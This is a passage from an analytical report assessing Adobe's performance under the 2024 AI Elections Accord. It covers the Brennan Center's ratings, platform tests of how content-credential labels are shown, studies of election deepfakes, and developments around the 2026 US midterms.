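Google and OpenAI received full marks. Adobe and Anthropic had the same totals (four commitments met, three partially met and one not met), but each fully met the four on which the other fell short. Adobe did well on provenance, standards and education, while Anthropic did well on testing its models and enforcing rules about their use.

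X has the weakest record of the seven, yet it outscored Adobe on addressing deceptive content. X had written policies against misleading synthetic media and election interference, and described them to Warner. The raters did not check how X applied them, so a company with explicit rules and weak enforcement could score higher than one with few election rules and very little election content.

### What "not met" means

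Every "not met" rating went to a company that hadn't reported on the commitment, so none of these ratings shows that a company failed to act. According to the Brennan Center's appendix, 65.5 percent of them went to companies that had submitted no report, and the other 34.5 percent went to companies whose reports left the commitment out.

OpenAI's rating on commitment 2 changed with what it reported. Its reply to Warner and its entry on the progress page did not mention assessing existing models, and both earned "not met". Its rating rose to "met" after its answer to the Brennan Center's own request described a network of outside testers and work with two evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research. Some of that testing may well have happened before the earlier reports.

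Adobe's "not met" on assessing models therefore doesn't show that the company did no testing. Adobe seems to have at least thought about the risk. It said it had chosen to keep Donald Trump and Joe Biden out of Firefly's training data. In April 2024, Adobe (2024) also described a "multi-layered, continuous review and moderation approach" for blocking and removing content that broke its policies. But these precautions don't establish that Adobe tested the finished model to see what election fakes people could make with it.

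Adobe's silence about risk assessments is still some evidence that it did not carry them out. Warner had not asked about them, so Adobe had a fair reason to leave them out of its first reply. But the accord's progress page was for reporting on all eight commitments, and in December companies were asked to address each one by number. Anthropic used its entry on the AI Elections Accord page to describe tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico and several European countries, and said it had published its method. Adobe could have reported any comparable work in a few sentences.

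The rule against outside information also affected the rating for commitment 4. Adobe Stock's existing rules against misleading news images address misinformation, though they do not mention elections. The raters gave Adobe no credit for these rules, apparently because its submissions did not include them. Given these rules, the partial rating looks a little harsh.

The Brennan Center's method could also overrate companies, because a company could earn the same rating however few voters its lessons reached. Adobe's "met" on public awareness reflects the lesson plans and tools that it said it had provided, not how many people used them.

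### Whether commitments 3 and 4 suit Adobe

The accord does not make clear whether commitments 3 and 4 cover Adobe, which is mainly a toolmaker. The Brennan Center applied both to Adobe, treating Adobe Stock as the distribution platform.

Truepic, which also makes provenance tools, got "not applicable" on commitments 2 and 4. Treating it differently from Adobe on commitment 4 is defensible, because Truepic runs no marketplace like Adobe Stock. On commitment 3, which covers detection, Truepic got a full "met" because it was helping social media companies read C2PA data. Adobe leads the group that gives away open-source tools for the same standard, but the raters counted those tools under commitments 5 and 8. The comparison suggests that Adobe could have scored higher on commitment 3 by presenting the same work differently.

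Adobe could apparently have avoided both partial ratings by telling Warner that the commitments did not apply to it, since the Brennan Center accepted such statements. Instead, Adobe was more open and described what Adobe Stock did, which exposed it to criticism.

The ratings seem fair on Stock, but less convincing where the raters marked Adobe down on detection for not describing a way to identify Firefly's output. The accord covers generators such as Firefly in its first two commitments, so tools for recognising Firefly's images would fit better under commitment 1, which Adobe had already met.

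### The separate White House pledges

Several signatories had also made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, beginning in July 2023. Those commitments cover broader matters, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, and the Brennan Center's ratings of Adobe do not indicate how well it would score on them.

The evaluation nevertheless mixed the two sets of promises slightly. In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked Amazon about both at once. Amazon's answer, which Schrantz (2025) sent on 28 January, described testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models, but did not mention elections. The raters still moved Amazon from "partially met" to "met" on assessing models for deceptive election content. Meta had received only a partial rating on the same commitment because it gave no details of tests for such content. The raters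 evidently did not hold every company to the same standard, so small differences between companies' ratings should carry little weight.

### What the Brennan Center recommended

The Brennan Center acknowledged that the main weakness of its evidence was that nobody outside the companies could verify it. For any future accord, it recommended detailed reporting rules and a role for civil society groups from the start. It also proposed independent audits, which signatories would pay for through a common fund and a board of outside experts would supervise. It wanted journalists, academics and the public to keep watching, and argued that voluntary promises could not replace enforceable regulation.

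An audit would have helped most with the parts of Adobe's record that are hardest to judge. An auditor could have asked for Firefly's test results, if there were any, and the number of election images that Adobe Stock refused or removed, and Adobe would have had to reply.

Calls for regular reports continued after the 2024 elections. Warner (2026) wrote again to technology companies, including Adobe, in March 2026. That June, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to publish periodic transparency reports and commit to extending the accord to future elections.

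## Whether the labels reached voters, and what Adobe did after 2024

A Content Credential can inform a voter only if the tool attaches it, the platform preserves it on upload or reads it before discarding it, the platform shows a label, and the viewer notices and understands the label. Adobe controlled only the first step. The others depended on voters and on the social networks, the largest of which had also signed the Munich accord.

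### What platforms supported by November 2024

LinkedIn had gone furthest in showing the labels to users. In the AI Elections Accord's September 2024 progress update, it reported putting a "Cr" icon on images and videos that carried C2PA metadata. Members could click the icon to see where the file came from and whether AI had made or edited it. TikTok announced in May that it would automatically label uploads generated with other companies' AI tools if they carried Content Credentials. Fortune (2024) listed Adobe among the companies whose files would qualify.

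In May, Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators if it detected signals that the industry had agreed on. In September, less than two months before the US election, it made the "AI info" label harder to find on content that AI had only edited, by moving it into the post's menu. This is reasonable for a photograph from which an AI tool has removed a speck of dust, but the change also applies to a photograph of a real candidate if someone has used Photoshop's Generative Fill to put an envelope of cash in the candidate's hand.

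Google had joined C2PA's steering committee but was still "actively exploring" how to use credentials in Search, YouTube and its advertising business. YouTube's labels for realistic synthetic video relied on creators to disclose it. In mid-October YouTube added a "Captured with a camera" note, which used C2PA metadata to verify a video's origins and any edits, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). The note could help videographers show that their footage was real, but it did not flag fakes. It appeared in the expanded description, and only when the creator had used supported equipment.

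X did not take part in the system. Twitter belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

### Upload tests

No broad test from before the 2024 vote seems to exist of how platforms treated labelled files. Later tests suggest that announced support for the labels often did not work.

In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a credential identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and appeared only if they opened the description. One clip is a very small sample, but TikTok and LinkedIn had both promised in 2024 to use such credentials to label AI video.

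Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a much larger audit that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Adobe's Andy Parsons conceded that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He said many platforms read the data but sometimes used it internally without showing it to users, and that he expected display to increase in the coming months.

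Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers a second audit that month, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

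Labels can fail to appear partly because companies mark files in different ways. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from the press industry's technical standards body, explains that Meta's generator wrote its AI mark into an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field.

The most useful test for judging Adobe took place six weeks before the 2026 midterms. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) prompted ten AI tools, including Adobe's, for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. On 21 September they uploaded the resulting 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube too. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 percent).

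Adobe's files carried valid credentials, and platforms labelled four of the seven uploads:

| Platform | Adobe image | Adobe video |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Labelled | Labelled |
| TikTok | Not labelled | Labelled |
| X | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| YouTube | Not tested | Labelled |

The labels on Instagram and YouTube seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. If so, a person scrolling past would have seen a label on only one of Adobe's seven uploads. X's failure is odd, because it labelled files from OpenAI, Google and Runway that also carried credentials. The test used only two Adobe files, so it can't establish a general labelling rate for Adobe, but it shows that a correctly attached credential did not guarantee a visible label.

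The test conditions were also favourable, because nobody had tried to remove the marks before uploading. The platforms stripped most of the original provenance signals from the test uploads, so anyone who downloaded a picture and reposted it elsewhere would usually pass on a file without its credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts from late August 2026. Among those they found with keywords such as "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33 percent) had a platform label.

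### Whether viewers understand the labels

Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, cited by The Washington Post, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed viewers that it was fake. But *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, points out that a visible label can show only how an image was made, not why. A campaign's harmless illustration and a forged image of a scandal can carry the same label.

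Other research reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people were confused about what AI labels mean, and that labels can make them doubt true claims illustrated with AI. Labels can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. This is a serious problem for a system that catches only some fakes, because voters used to seeing labels may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

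Some voters will ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated. In a Brennan Center analysis, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) found that most chatbots did not check for the digital labels that California now requires in AI-generated images.

### The fakes that circulated in 2024

Even perfect labelling of Adobe's images would have addressed only a small part of the problem in 2024. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* covers 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, tracked from autumn 2023. AI-generated audio appeared in 69 percent of them and video in 55 percent, with many combining the two. Still images, the format for which Adobe's credentials were most developed, appeared in 20 percent.

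Other counts are larger or smaller because researchers used different definitions and sources. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment, covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one incident. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known source. The count includes all uses of generative AI, not only deceptive fakes.

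In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that 39 of 78 cases collected by WIRED had no deceptive intent. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project's finding that cheapfakes, which are made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election.

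A forger could avoid AI labels by turning off Content Credentials in Photoshop and pasting a false endorsement onto a real photograph by hand.

Little is known about whether anyone used Adobe's products to make the fakes of 2024. The main published figures sort cases by medium, country, intent or source, not by software. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a Purdue University database of political deepfakes that records watermarks and labels, but the overview of its variables has no entry for the tool used. No reported case from 2024 seems to involve Firefly, which is slightly reassuring, but the evidence is weak because almost half of the incidents in the largest count have no known source, let alone a known tool.

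### The Biden robocall

Provenance could do almost nothing about the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a political consultant had hired a magician to make the recording.

Even if the voice generator had attached a flawless credential to the audio file, the credential would have stayed on the caller's computer, because a telephone line transmits sound, not the file. The person answering had no icon to click and nothing to upload to a checking site. A watermark in the sound might have helped an investigator afterwards, but it would not have warned the voter during the call. Signed recordings from Biden's campaign would not have helped much either, since people don't expect to verify a phone call that way.

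Older rules did more. The Federal Communications Commission already policed robocalls, whether or not they used AI, and it fined the perpetrator $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and that it is unclear how many people believed the president was calling them personally. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

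The robocall is an extreme case, since most fakes in the studies circulated where a label was at least possible. But the robocall came a few weeks before the companies met in Munich, and Adobe's main contribution could not have stopped it.

### The case for provenance

Adobe's defenders could fairly argue that Content Credentials are best used to help honest photographers and campaigns prove where a file came from, rather than to catch forgers. This use could become more valuable as fakes improve, because politicians can dismiss genuine, embarrassing footage as AI-generated. A news organisation can respond with a signed record from the camera. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", and says it belongs alongside other protections.

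Such a system also becomes more valuable as more cameras, editors and platforms support it, so an early failure does not prove that it will never work. By September 2026, 15 of the 17 files in the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues carried AI marks that standard tools could detect. The companies making generators were mostly marking their output. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they look for credentials or similar signals, including Behance, Adobe's site for creative portfolios.

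One problem with this defence is that stripping credentials harms honest sources at least as much as dishonest ones. A forger loses nothing when a platform removes them, but a campaign loses the proof it attached to a genuine photograph.

Some of the recent progress may also have come from detection, which Adobe told Senator Warner in 2024 was not yet accurate enough. The share of posts labelled on YouTube rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the reason may be a detection system YouTube introduced in May. Provenance is still more certain than detection. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its detector applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

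On balance, the defence is a good argument for building the system, but a much less convincing account of what the system did for voters in 2024, when adoption was low and the public had little practice reading the labels.

### Adobe after the accord expired

In October 2024 Adobe announced Content Authenticity, a free web app that lets people attach credentials to their own work. The public beta did not open until April 2025, so a small campaign or local photographer could not have relied on it during the 2024 elections. Adobe also remained in the EU's disinformation code and was still filing reports under it in March 2026.

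The accord's commitments ran only "through 2024". In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable with 25 people from technology companies, politics, universities and civil society. According to the conference's AI Elections Accord page, they discussed the accord and the future of AI and elections. The page does not mention any new commitments.

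The companies seem not to have signed a successor to the accord, judging by two requests made in 2026. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged platforms to renew their 2024 promises. Two months later, an open letter from Verified Voting asked for an extension.

Laws began to take over part of the accord's role. California's AI Transparency Act took effect for makers of large generative AI systems on 2 August 2026, as did new transparency duties under the EU's AI Act. But California's requirements for large online platforms start in 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). During the 2026 midterms, California therefore required makers of these systems to mark their output but did not yet require social networks to show the marks.

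Both laws also require AI companies to offer a public tool for checking whether their systems made a file. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers 13 providers, including Adobe. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated detector, and only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. These totals do not show how Adobe did.

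### Warner's letter of March 2026

On 16 March 2026, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies about the coming midterms. A week earlier, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

The copy that Warner (2026) addressed to Shantanu Narayen, Adobe's chief executive, asks makers of AI models and editing software to:

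- attach content credentials and other signals, including prominent visible watermarks, to any media made with their products
- require the same of companies that resell or repackage their tools
- share detection methods or internal classifiers with platforms, other vendors and trustworthy news organisations
- set up rapid-response channels where journalists and civil society groups can have suspicious media checked
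- give victims of impersonation a clear way to report it
- look for impersonation campaigns themselves and contact the victims promptly

Adobe was close to meeting Warner's first request, which was for marks on "any media", including edited work. It had long attached credentials to Firefly's images, but in 2024 it let Photoshop users choose whether to add them. Warner also wanted visible watermarks. In the September 2026 test, Rijsbosch and colleagues found metadata and a valid credential in Adobe's files but listed no visible watermark. They did find one on files from Google's Gemini and TikTok's sister app CapCut.

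The requests on detection and impersonation went further beyond Adobe's established approach. They call for a company to help identify fakes that have lost their credentials, and to staff that work during a campaign. The Brennan Center had found little about either in Adobe's earlier reports.

Unlike the 2024 letter, this one had no deadline or numbered questions. Warner "strongly" encouraged the measures and invited public commitments. No public reply from Adobe is known, though it may have answered privately.

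### The 2026 midterms

AI was much more visible in this campaign. Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that observers had identified more than 200 political advertisements made with AI by late October. No federal law regulated the practice. Parties and candidates openly published some of this material. A credential on such an advertisement could confirm that the party published it and that AI made the pictures, but the scene could still mislead anyone who missed the label.

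OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published plans for the 2026 midterms. When Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) compared them, no other major platform had issued a statement on generative AI in that year's elections. There is no public evidence that Adobe had a programme for the midterms, whether a plan like these or work with the parties like its project at the 2024 conventions. Its general labelling system was still running, as the September upload test showed.
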